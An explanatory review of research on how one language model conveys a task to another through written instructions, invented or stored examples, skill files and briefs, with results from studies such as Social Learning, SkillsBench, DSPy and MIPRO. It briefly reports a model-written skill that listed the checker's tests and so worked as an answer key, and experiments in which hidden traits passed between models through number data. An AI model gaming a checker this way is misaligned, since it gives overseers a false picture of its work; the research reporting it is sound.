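Written instructions can work less well than examples because the sender never found a rule, because it wrote the rule down badly, or because the receiver failed to carry out a good one. Only the first is tacit knowledge. GPT-3's results on the lizard rules look like tacit knowledge, since the model couldn't recognise the rule it was following. GPT-4o's results on number lists look more like poor writing, because testing its drafts recovered most of the loss. For a capable sender and a task with a short rule, poor writing probably explains most of the gap. For tasks that depend on resemblance to past cases, such as sorting customers by habit, more of the skill may be tacit, and better writing would help less.

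There is little evidence about the strongest current models. None of these studies measured the gap between what a large reasoning model can learn from examples and what it can write down. Such a model might test several drafts of a rule in its chain of thought without being told to. We don't yet know whether it can still have a skill that it can't state.

A sender can test its own case on the fifty messages it held back earlier. It gives one fresh instance the remaining corrected messages and another only its written instruction, then has both sort the fifty. Suppose the instance with the examples sorts 47 correctly and the one with the instruction sorts 41, a gap of 12 points. If the first instance alone got seven messages right and the second alone got one right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the gap is probably real but not certain.

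The seven lost messages can show which kind of gap it is. If three of them are requests for a free month, the sender may see that it left out a practice it could easily add in one sentence. But the messages may instead be ones like "So what are you going to do about it?", which share no feature the sender can name. If several redrafts still fail on such messages, the knowledge is tacit for practical purposes, and the sender should pass on the messages themselves. It then needs new messages to check the result, because it has fitted the instruction to the fifty.

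## What happens when one model writes the message for another?

A company may not want its customers' real messages in every worker's prompt, because they contain names, payments and complaints. The sender then has to convey the task without passing on the examples it learned from. In *Social Learning*, Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) set up this situation with Google's PaLM 2-S as both sender and receiver. Each sender had private examples of a task, and the receiver had none. Each sender could either invent new examples or write an instruction.

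The invented examples came about in four steps:

1. The researchers split the data at random among eight senders.
2. Each sender put some of its private examples in a prompt, with no instruction, and let the model continue the list. After several solved problems, a likely continuation is another solved problem.
3. The sender kept the continuations that the model itself rated most probable.
4. A program drew examples at random from everything the senders had invented and put them in the receiver's prompt.

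A single sender wrote the instruction after reading eight private examples. It had one attempt to describe the format and any patterns, and it was told in its prompt that the receiver would get no other hint.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tasks, averaged over five runs. In Lambada, the receiver supplies the missing last word of a passage, and in BoolQ, it answers a yes/no question about a passage. In the last task, it recovers a word that has a random punctuation mark or space inserted after each letter.

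| What the receiver got | Lambada | BoolQ | GSM8K | SMS spam | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the input | 69.8 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Instruction by the researchers | 77.5 | 90.2 | 15.6 | 94.0 | 34.9 |
| Instruction by PaLM 2-S | 85.1 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 40.4 |
| Instruction by GPT-3.5 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 4.1 | 85.4 | 59.2 |
| Eight invented examples | 88.1 | 88.7 | 63.4 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
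| Eight original examples | 88.4 | 90.5 | 64.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |

Invented examples did about as well as real ones on Lambada and GSM8K, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The instruction written by PaLM 2-S lost 3 points on Lambada and 34 on the punctuation task, but it beat the invented examples on the spam task.

The zero on GSM8K comes mostly from the format. The scoring program looked for the answer after four hash signs, and many of the instructions didn't mention them. A receiver that left out the signs scored zero even if its arithmetic was right. But missing format instructions can't be the whole cause, because the researchers' own instruction described the signs and asked for step-by-step work, and it still scored only 15.6. One original example scored 63.6, and sixteen gave the same score. Either PaLM 2-S couldn't reliably follow a correct description of the format,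 or it reasoned worse without a solution in view, and we can't tell which from these scores. Newer models probably have less of this weakness, since those that Cheng and colleagues tested did as well on GSM8K with a short instruction as with eight solutions.

Some of the invented mathematics problems had wrong solutions, but the receiver performed no worse. Mohtashami and colleagues explain this as Min and colleagues explained their results with random labels, by saying that the model could already do the task. A sender that invents messages for "Desk 4" and "Desk 7" can't assume that the receiver can already do the task.

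### A sender that prefers one class

The invented examples did worst on spam detection, probably because PaLM 2-S wrote ordinary messages more readily than spam. This skew helped when the receiver saw only one example, and it scored 90.2 with an invented example and 59.1 with a real one. With eight examples the skew hurt, and the receiver scored 86.5 with invented examples and 96.0 with real ones.

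The early advantage probably comes from the names of the labels, which the prompt didn't list. A single real spam message showed the receiver the label "spam" but not its opposite, and the receiver often answered "ham", a term for legitimate mail, which counted as wrong. An invented example was more likely to carry the label "not spam", which makes the other label easy to guess. When the researchers listed both labels in the prompt, the receiver scored 92.7 with no examples. Eight real examples raised this to 96.8, and eight invented ones lowered it to 91.5.

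BoolQ had a milder version of the same problem. Most of the questions the senders invented had the answer "yes", and some had no yes/no answer. The score was 70.5 with one invented example and 89.8 with one real example, but the difference nearly disappeared with sixteen examples.

Having the senders vote on the candidates made the skew worse on the spam task. Each sender held back some private data, measured each candidate's probability under the model as a continuation of that data, and voted for the highest. On most tasks this improved the choice when the prompt had room for a moderate number of examples. On spam, the most probable candidate tends to be another ordinary message, so the winners were even more one-sided. A sender that knows the labels could avoid much of this by choosing the label first and then writing a message to fit it, but the method of Mohtashami and colleagues did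 not do this.

Senders running on a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, could still teach PaLM 2-S with a small loss in performance, and on Lambada and GSM8K their invented examples mostly did as well as real ones. Fewer than 0.1% of the invented examples repeated a private example word for word. To look for subtler leaks, the researchers planted a secret, such as a four-digit code, in the senders' data. They then ranked it against 999 codes they had not planted, by how probable each became after the finished message. If nothing leaked, the planted secret would rank about 500th on average and come first in about one run in a thousand. It ranked between 435th and 467th on average and came first in 3 to 8 runs out of 100. For a company with private messages, inventing examples therefore reduces the exposure of customers' details but does not remove it.

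### Skill files that models write for themselves

The written message has since become a standard product called a skill, a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts, reference material or worked examples. Skills are for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from professional work such as geoscience, finance and network security, and a program checks each result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that lets the model run commands), skills that people had written or selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

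Li and colleagues also had models write the skills. One instance was given a general guide to writing skills and the task, but was told not to solve it. It wrote one or more skills for that type of task. A fresh instance then did the task using those skills, without seeing the first instance's reasoning.

| Harness and model | No skill | Skill by the model | Skill by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
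| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

These strong 2026 models did worse when given skills they had written themselves. The researchers examined some of the runs and found that the content of the skills was only part of the problem. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the solver never opened the skills, so their content can't have affected the outcome. In Claude Code, the writer and solver shared one trial. On one task, the writer produced a correct file, left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and used up the trial writing the skill.

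When solvers did read the skills, they could repeat the skills' mistakes. One skill stated with certainty that a 3D scan used millimetres, both solver runs converted the units without question, and the calculated mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill for the task warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, which makes the example less damning. The clearest success was also doubtful, because that skill listed the items the checker would test and so worked as an answer key.

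Other measurements also show a loss, but its size varies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports earlier SkillsBench figures in which model-written skills lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. In the tests of *Skill∞* (2026), the score was 42.9% with model-written skills and 45.5% with no skill.

The sender in these tests had very little to send, because it had the same weights as the receiver, had read the same task, and had no record of past attempts. The senders in *Social Learning*, by contrast, had examples that the receiver had not seen. A message from one instance to an identical one can save the receiver some thinking, but it can't add facts about the task unless the sender got them from somewhere else. Skills written by people helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7 points, where a model's training already covers more of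 what a skill could contain. *SkillGenBench* (2026) also notes that the model in these tests writes its skill after seeing the task and uses it at once, while a useful library has to exist before the tasks arrive.

A sender does better when it can test its drafts. *Skill∞* describes a method for optimising skill files automatically, starting from a generic one. Its skills reached a 60.7% pass rate, against 56.4% for skills written by people. Measuring how each draft performs gives the optimiser information that a model writing a single unaided draft doesn't have. As with GEPA's instructions, the improvement came from written text alone, so the poor results above don't mean that models can't write useful messages for one another.

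The human-written skills also suggest what such a message should contain. Long ones helped least. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium-length skills. Five tasks is a small sample, but tasks with four or more skills also gained less than the rest. The most helpful skills contained information the agent couldn't have guessed, such as the quirks of a data source or the exact file format the checker required. On 13 of the 87 tasks the skill lowered the score, usually because it prescribed one complicated procedure without specifying when to use a simpler one.

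A skill also has to be loaded by the agent that needs it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compares agents that had to load the right skills with agents that chose for themselves, sometimes among distracting ones. Performance fell substantially as the choice became harder. Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the human-written skills, so whether an agent loads the right skill seems to depend on how the harness presents it. A sender can avoid this problem by writing directly into the receiver's prompt.

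### Explaining to a weaker model

A stronger sender knows things that a weaker receiver doesn't, so it can put more useful information in its message. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a teacher model write explanations for a student model on reasoning questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, Flan-T5-Large got 58% right with its own explanations and 63% with those of the larger Flan-T5-XL. The larger model's accuracy fell when it used the smaller model's explanations.

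Explaining every question wasn't the best policy. Saha and colleagues had the teacher predict how confident the student would be in the right answer with an explanation and without one, and ranked the questions by the difference:

expected benefit = predicted confidence with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

Suppose the teacher expects an explanation to raise the student's confidence from 30% to 80% on one question and from 85% to 90% on another. The expected benefits are 0.5 and 0.05, so it explains the first. When the teacher explained the 40% of questions with the largest expected benefits, the student's accuracy reached 71%. Further explanations lowered accuracy, which fell back to 63% when the teacher explained everything. Accuracy reached 81% when the teacher used the student's reported confidence instead of estimating it, so its estimates were useful but rough. The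 71% also depended on the teacher knowing the correct answers. When it had to rely on its own answers, the benefit shrank to about 2 points.

Tailoring the explanations themselves helped less. The teacher saw examples in which a human explanation had corrected this student's wrong answer, and it wrote similar explanations of its own. This raised peak accuracy from 71% to about 73%. With a stronger pair, LLaMA-65B teaching LLaMA-7B, the gain was 2.4 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

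In the experiment closest to a sender's job, the 65-billion-weight teacher explained two solved questions per round, and the student received these as demonstrations for test questions that came without explanations. Over five rounds the student's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% for the same kind of demonstrations without explanations. When the student's prompt contained its own explanations, its accuracy fell from round to round. Saha and colleagues suspect that it was copying its own poor reasoning.

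All these models are old and small, and the student could learn a lot from its teacher. Two instances of the same model have no such difference in knowledge, and the last result shows what can go wrong between them if nobody checks the message.

### Earlier runs as examples

One simple way to check examples is to keep only those from successful attempts. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave agents a store of successful runs, each a full record of the agent's plan, reasoning, actions and observations on a task. The store began with 4 to 18 runs that people had provided and grew with each new success. At each step, the agent (GPT-4o mini) looked up the six to ten most similar runs and read the relevant parts as examples.

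| Task | Only the runs people provided | With all successful runs added | Best method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text game (ALFWorld) | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| Database queries (InterCode-SQL) | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Combining elements into new ones (Wordcraft) | 55% | 64% | 72% |

The gain on ALFWorld matched the gain from switching to GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the original runs. It came from 3,500 practice tasks, but 100 were enough to reach 84%. On all three benchmarks, most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the practice.

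A successful run can still be a bad example. Some agents reached the goal despite a poor decision along the way, and a later agent that copies the decision may not be so lucky. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each run τ by what happened to the agents that read it:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The sums cover the tasks in which an agent retrieved the run, fᵢ is the number of times agents retrieved it during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. For example, if agents retrieved a run five times in successful tasks and fifteen times in failed ones, Q is 5/20, or 0.25. For each practice task, the researchers then kept only the successful run with the highest Q. This helped on database queries and Wordcraft and made little difference on ALFWorld.

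Early luck also mattered. Five stores built by the same procedure had noticeably different success rates because the first few runs influenced the later ones. To address this, the researchers built several stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best.

The experienced instance with two hundred corrected messages could run a small version of this. It would have to track which messages its workers read before each mistake and drop the ones that repeatedly appear before mistakes.

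### Copied mistakes

Without a check for mistakes, the same process can make agents worse. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), agents also stored past tasks with their own outputs and read the most similar ones before a new task. When a stored task closely resembled the new one, the new output usually resembled the stored output too, even if the stored output was wrong. An agent that copies a mistake and stores its own result adds another copy of the mistake to the examples that later agents read.

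The researchers compared four rules for what to store, mostly with GPT-4o mini. One agent answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
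| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing none, clearly so for the first two agents. The driving agent did worse with runs that a language model had approved than with only its starting examples, so a lenient checker isn't enough. The strictest rule did best for every agent, but it simulated a person checking every result, and a company that has someone to do that may not need the agent.

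### Rules that come back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can persist after the rule that caused it is deleted. Suppose a sender writes, wrongly, that requests for account credit go to Support. The workers follow this rule, so the log shows credit requests going to Support. Someone deletes the rule, but the next sender reads in the log that credit requests always went to Support and writes the rule again.

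Their experiments tested what an agent should keep from its earlier runs, using three benchmarks (ALFWorld, an online shopping simulator and a set of text-based science experiments) and three models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B). The average success rates on new tasks across the nine combinations were as follows.

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
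| Written rules from the runs | 49.0% |
| Rules and runs | 49.3% |
| The runs | 53.5% |
| The runs, with fresh guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Agents that kept the runs did better than agents that kept the rules in seven of the nine combinations, and in the other two the rules led by about a point or less. Zhang and colleagues gave their models three successful attempts picked at random and found no consistent advantage for examples over written advice. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents here looked up runs suited to the task.

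The last row is the method Wang and colleagues propose. It stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves some runs and either reads them directly or writes guidance from them. The guidance may describe actions worth copying, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses based on what worked on similar tasks before, and it throws the guidance away after the task. Like Insight-to-Solve, which turned worked solutions into advice, the method produces guidance only once the new task is known.

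Stored rules can help one receiving model and badly hurt another, and averages hide this. ExpeL, an older method that collects general rules from past runs, raised Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.4% to 88.0% but cut Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

The results are consistent with rules returning but don't prove it. Wang and colleagues found that earlier rules were associated with later ones, though the same association would appear if a model tended to make the same mistake each time it read similar runs. Their method doesn't fully prevent rules from returning, because guidance that misleads a worker still affects the stored run.

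### Drift along a chain

So far, each sender has written its message from a source, such as examples or a log. In a longer chain, each receiver becomes the next sender and has only the message it received to work from, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies such chains of language models using a design from research on human culture. One instance carries out a task on a text, such as a story, and the next instance works from the result. The paper's central idea is that texts may drift toward an attractor. If the changes at each step tend in one direction instead of cancelling out, texts that started out different should end up alike.

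Some invented numbers show how this could affect an instruction. Suppose the company's rule includes an unusual exception, that requests for a free month go to Billing. Each rewriting loses the exception with probability a = 0.10, because it looks like a detail. A rewriter that doesn't find the exception adds it with probability b = 0.01. If p is the chance that the current version includes it, the chance for the next version is

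p′ = (1 − a)·p + b·(1 − p)

If the first message has the exception, p is 60% after five rewritings and 18% after twenty. If it doesn't, p is 8% after twenty. Both chains approach b / (a + b), about 9%, so after enough rewritings the message depends little on the company's original rule and mostly on what the model tends to write.

Real chains may not behave this simply, but the spam experiment shows the kind of bias that would make a chain drift. PaLM 2-S read a balanced set of messages and generated a set with too little spam. If a receiver had used that set as its own examples and generated more, the share of spam would probably have fallen again. The vote among senders favoured whatever the model found most probable, so it would have sped up the decline. Giving every rewriter the original message as well as the latest version can stop the drift.

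### Traits that nobody meant to send

A sender might also pass on one of its own traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues found this happening through training. They prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, which never mention cats. The second model sometimes showed the same obsession, for example by answering a question about its favourite animal with a pun on purring. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

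A worker's weights stay fixed when it reads examples in its prompt, so the effect can't occur there in the form the experiments found. The title of the 2026 paper narrows the effect further by attributing it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for its customers, so it's hard to tell whether that explanation covers the GPT results. Numbers from a cat-loving sender might still influence a receiver through the prompt, but experiments on fine-tuning can't settle that.

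Traits that show in the text are a more practical worry. A sender whose prompt tells it to be cheerful may well write cheerful examples, and a receiver that copies their tone will send cheerful replies to people who have lost money. Explanations can also make a receiver perform worse even when they contain no deliberate falsehoods. In one test, Saha and colleagues had the teacher explain the questions where it predicted its explanations would help least or do harm. By the time it had explained 60% of the questions, the student was doing no better than guessing.

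## What should a decomposition scheme pass to its workers?

A decomposition scheme repeats the hand-off from sender to worker many times. It breaks a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, which researchers call factored cognition. Ought, a research organisation that wants to use machine learning for deliberation, starts its *Factored Cognition* project from a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast, equally capable copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the three layers contain 10,101 people and do about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method for training AI systems on tasks too complicated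 for a person to judge directly. The method builds up a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems.

Such schemes may lose tacit knowledge, which people build up over thousands of cases and a worker can't build up in 15 minutes. Some knowledge also surfaces only when something triggers it. For example, when a colleague suggests an approach, someone who tried it last month remembers that it failed, but might not have thought to mention that in a note. For language models, how much this matters depends on where the skill is stored.

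### What a message can add when the weights are the same

Two instances of one model have the same weights, so the worker already has any skill the sender got from training, even if neither can put it into words. The worker lacks only what the sender's prompt has added, such as two hundred corrected messages, the user's wishes or the results of a search.

Let θ be what the worker needs to know, D everything in the sender's prompt, X the text that the worker gets anyway, W the shared weights and M the message. If the sender writes M using only D and W, then

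I(θ; M | W, X) ≤ I(θ; D | W, X)

Here I measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, a message can't contain more information about the task than the material it came from. If the sender has read nothing but X, both sides of the inequality are zero. The models that wrote their own skill files in SkillsBench were close to that position.

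The inequality describes an ideal reader, who immediately draws every possible conclusion from W and X. A real worker can't, so if a sender has spent an hour finding which of forty files contains a fault, passing on the answer saves the worker that hour, even if the worker could have read the same files. The sender may also have checked its work against something outside the model, such as a test program or a staff member's correction, and the result of that check is new information. A message between identical instances can therefore add what the sender had in its prompt, what it computed and the results of its checks. Anything else in the message can only cue something the worker could already do.

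Cues can still help a lot, because a model often fails at things it is able to do. But an instruction like "be careful and consider all the relevant factors" probably adds nothing.

### A date format, a filing rule and a good reply

Suppose 200 workers each read a contract and return its date, and a program collects the dates. The weights don't determine whether a worker writes "9 May 2026" or "2026-05-09", so workers left to choose won't all use the same format. The message to them has to specify the format, which takes only one sentence or one example.

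A scheme can also leave the workers unchanged and fix the format of their answers afterwards. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, scored GPT-3's mathematics with a program that looked for the number after the words "answer is". It missed correct solutions that ended differently, for instance with a sentence about how many packs of gum someone will need. When the researchers used a second prompt to extract the answer from each solution, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on one set of problems and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K.

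A private rule is different, because the sender first has to find it in its data. In the filing test by Nguyen and colleagues, 60 policies were possible, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. One sentence naming the two required properties conveys all of that information. Any given message goes to folder A under a quarter of the policies, so learning where it went gives at most about 0.8 bits on average. With seven sorted messages drawn at random, even an ideal reader would, on average, fall just short of identifying the policy. The instruction is much shorter than the examples, provided that the sender has found the right rule. If the sender has misread its data, the instruction will be wrong and nothing in it will help the reader correct the error, whereas copied examples still contain the evidence.

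Suppose the workers write replies to customers, and the sender can tell which replies the company would like but can't say why. If the sender learned this in training, the workers know it too, and asking them for a good reply is enough. If the sender learned it from two hundred replies that staff accepted or rejected, workers given the same request will follow the model's general taste instead of the company's. Examples can show them some of the difference. Accepted replies alone don't show what the staff objected to, so pairing a rejected reply with an accepted one for the same customer would probably help more.

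The sender could also judge drafts. It can pick the better of two without explaining why it is better, and the scheme could give the chosen drafts to later workers as examples. The sender's mistakes would also become examples, and none of the studies so far compares this arrangement with a written style guide.

### A separate prompt for each step

Khot and colleagues built one of the first general systems in which every worker has examples of its own step. One of their tasks is to take the letter at a given position in each word of a name and join the letters. A decomposer instance reads a few examples of such questions broken into steps, with each step labeled with the name of the worker that should do it. The decomposer then writes the first step for a new question. A controlling program sends that step to the named worker and returns the answer to the decomposer, which writes the next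 step.

The workers have separate prompts for splitting text into parts, finding a letter and joining letters. The examples in these prompts don't have to come from the main task. The splitting examples include the letters of "C++", and the joining examples include a case with no space between the letters. GPT-3 couldn't reliably find the letter at a given position, even with examples, so the researchers divided that step again. One worker lists the letters with their positions, and another picks the letter at the right position.

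The examples covered the first, fourth and last letters, and the whole-task prompts used names of three words. The tests asked for the third letter, and some names had four or five words. The separate prompts scored close to 100% throughout, while chain-of-thought prompts got worse as the names got longer. Khot and colleagues also put the same steps in the same order in one prompt, which still did worse. On a second task, reversing lists by repeatedly halving them, the single-prompt version failed. They attribute this to the prompt becoming too long and convoluted.

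Separate prompts also leave more room for examples. On questions about invented films and awards, the GPT-3 prompt held only 2,049 tokens, and the researchers had to shorten the material to fit at least four worked solutions. Each worker that answered one part of a question had eight examples, and the separate prompts were more accurate. Giving each type of question its own worker raised accuracy slightly more.

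For questions that needed several Wikipedia articles, each retrieval step returned the documents along with its answer. The last worker then answered the original question from all the collected paragraphs, so it didn't have to rely on the earlier steps' conclusions. This version beat a single search on the whole question in all but one of the main comparisons.

These results don't compare examples with descriptions, because the prompted workers all learned their steps from examples. The gains also come from 2022 models, and a current reasoning model could probably join letters from a one-line request. The more lasting lesson is to choose each worker's examples to fit its own step, because most of a worked solution to the whole problem covers steps that other workers do.

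### Demonstrations that a program collects from itself

Someone has to write those examples, and for a middle step there may be no record of a good answer. A company may know which team should have handled a message without having any examples of a good search query for its policy documents. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, solved this by having the program collect examples from its own runs. The programmer describes each step mainly by naming its inputs and outputs, as in "context, question -> search_query". The toolkit then bootstraps the demonstrations:

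1. It takes a practice question, usually with the correct final answer.
2. It runs a teacher program on the question and records what goes into and comes out of every step. By default the teacher is the same program without demonstrations. It can run several times with more randomness, so that the attempts differ.
3. A metric scores the final result, for example by checking whether the answer is right.
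4. If the run passes, the toolkit keeps the input and output of each step as a possible demonstration for the worker that does that step. It discards failed runs.
5. It puts different sets of these demonstrations in the workers' prompts, scores each version on validation questions and keeps the best.

One answer from the staff can therefore provide demonstrations for several workers. Wan and colleagues used the same source of examples for their comparison on single prompts.

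The default teacher has the same weights as its student, so the method is a good test of what identical instances can teach each other. The table gives accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems for a program that writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Eight questions with answers only | 63.0% | 27.3% |
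| The same, with reasoning written by people | 78.6% | 34.3% |
| The model's own successful runs | 80.3% | 43.3% |

The score in the last row is inflated because the search chose its demonstrations by their scores on these 300 problems. On the separate test set, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with its own runs and 72.4% with the human reasoning, so its own work helped it about as much as an expert's did. Its own demonstrations contained no mathematics that it lacked, but they showed which attempts had succeeded according to the metric. A pass conveys one bit of information if a model passes half the time, and almost four bits if it passes 7% of the time.

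A simpler program, which was supposed to give the answer without reasoning, shows how selection works. GPT-3.5 scored 25.2% on the test set without demonstrations and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping, with the improved program teaching the next one. Khattab and colleagues found in the resulting prompts that the demonstrations let the model reason inside the space for the answer. Nobody had asked for this, but the metric allowed it because it scored only the last number. Each round had a check, so repeated hand-offs improved the program, whereas unchecked ones might have let it drift.

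The metric usually checks only the final result, so a run with a faulty step can pass. Suppose a worker looks up the right policy 60% of the time, the right policy always leads to the right team, and a wrong one still leads there half the time because there are only two teams. Then 80% of runs pass, and a quarter of those contain the wrong policy. If the final answer were instead a number that a wrong policy produced only 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of the passing runs would contain the mistake. Bootstrapping is safest when the final answer is hard to guess. For a task like routing, it needs a metric that also checks the middle steps. Khattab and colleagues give one that accepts an answer only if it appears in the retrieved passages.

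### Searching for instructions and examples together

DSPy's first optimisers chose examples but didn't write instructions. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, added instruction writing with MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2. Optimising several workers' prompts is difficult because only the whole program gets a score, so if a program with four workers fails, the score doesn't show which prompt was at fault. With ten candidate instructions and ten sets of examples for each worker, there are also 100⁴, or a hundred million, combinations.

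MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for every worker. A model then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code and some successful runs. Finally, a statistical model predicts how well each combination of instructions and demonstrations will score, based on the combinations tried so far. MIPRO tries promising combinations on small batches of practice questions, updates the predictions, and periodically runs the best-scoring ones on the full practice set.

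The workers ran on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions. The table gives test scores averaged over five runs. Each of the two middle columns shows the best result from any method of its type, so chance inflates these scores slightly.

| Task | Starting prompt | Instructions only | Examples only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
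| HotPotQA (questions that need several documents) | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA with conditional formats | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (naming a flower from its measurements) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelt label | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no from patient data) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

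In the conditional version of HotPotQA, the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date, a place or something else, and a few examples can't show every case. The starting instruction contained these rules, and this was the only task where instructions alone beat examples alone.

Iris and heart disease are closer to a private rule. The starting prompts gave no criteria, and neither did the optimised instructions, although the model that wrote those instructions had seen the data. Examples raised the score by more than 50 points, but not all of that gain comes from learning the rule. Random guessing would get about half of the heart disease cases right, so a model that scores 26.8% must also be failing in some other way, perhaps by answering in a form that the metric doesn't accept, which examples would also fix.

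One wrong letter in a prompt shared by many workers can make every answer of one type wrong. In the other Iris task, the prompt asked for "versicolour" where the data had "versicolor". The misspelling was originally an accident, and with it the best score from examples fell from 94.1 to 58.7. Versicolor is one of three species, so the loss of about a third would fit a model that copied the prompt's spelling every time. Rewriting the instruction recovered some of the loss.

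Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tested what the writer of an instruction needs to know. On HotPotQA and HoVer, a writer that saw only examples and the scores of earlier instructions produced nothing better than the starting prompt (36.0 and 25.7). With summaries of the data and program, it reached 39.0 and 32.5. This agrees with the argument about shared weights, because the improvement came from extra material in the writer's prompt. On the third task, the score was 76.1 without the summaries and 73.5 with them, so irrelevant material can distract a writer too.

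The study is a weaker guide to identical instances because the instructions came from a different model from the workers. On ScoNe and HoVer, the demonstrations also came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that could supply knowledge the workers lacked. With newer models, instructions do better relative to demonstrations, since GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combination of instructions and demonstrations.

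### Briefs in ordinary language

Current agent products often delegate more simply. A lead instance writes a brief in ordinary language, and a fresh instance, usually called a subagent, works from it with its own tools and returns a report. These products usually don't search for the best wording, and the brief contains worked examples only if the lead adds them.

The shared-weights argument suggests that a brief should contain the facts that exist only in the lead's prompt. For a refund check, these might be that the customer changed plans on 3 May, that Billing confirmed the refund on 9 May, that an earlier search of the payment log found nothing, and that the reply must be a single word because a program will read it. A request for "a thorough and accurate check of this refund" tells the subagent almost nothing. The subagent's weights already cover how to check refunds in general, so the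 brief needs to explain the method only if the company's is unusual.

There is little direct evidence on briefs. SkillsBench has the closest measurements, but we can learn little from them about a brief placed directly in the prompt, because many of the solvers never opened the skill files. None of the studies covered here compares a written brief, a set of examples, and both together, using the same subagents on realistic work with current models.

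A lead that sends out all its briefs at once also can't add something later that it left out. In Decomposed Prompting, the decomposer gets each answer before it writes the next step. A lead that works this way can notice when a worker is about to repeat a failed approach and correct it, but the process takes longer because the workers can't all run at the same time.

### What 200 workers cost

Examples take up more of the prompt than instructions, and every worker has to read them. If each of 200 workers gets eight examples of 300 tokens, the examples come to

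200 × 8 × 300 = 480,000 tokens

A 150-token instruction takes 200 × 150 = 30,000 tokens, a sixteenth as many as the eight examples. A compromise of one instruction and two examples takes 150,000. The eight examples alone, at 2,400 tokens per prompt, would have overflowed the prompts that Khot and colleagues worked with in 2022. Current models have room for far more, so the choice now depends mostly on price.

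Examples take 2,250 more tokens per worker than an instruction, and whether that matters depends on what else the worker does. If a worker uses 50,000 tokens on its task and the scheme has to repeat every failed run once, the examples make up for their extra tokens if they lower the failure rate by 4.5 percentage points. If a worker uses only 10,000 tokens, they have to lower it by 22.5 points. For a worker that reads one short message and answers "Billing", the examples account for nearly all the tokens. Some providers charge less for a passage that many prompts share, which reduces the cost of eight fixed examples but helps much less when a program fetches different ones for each worker.

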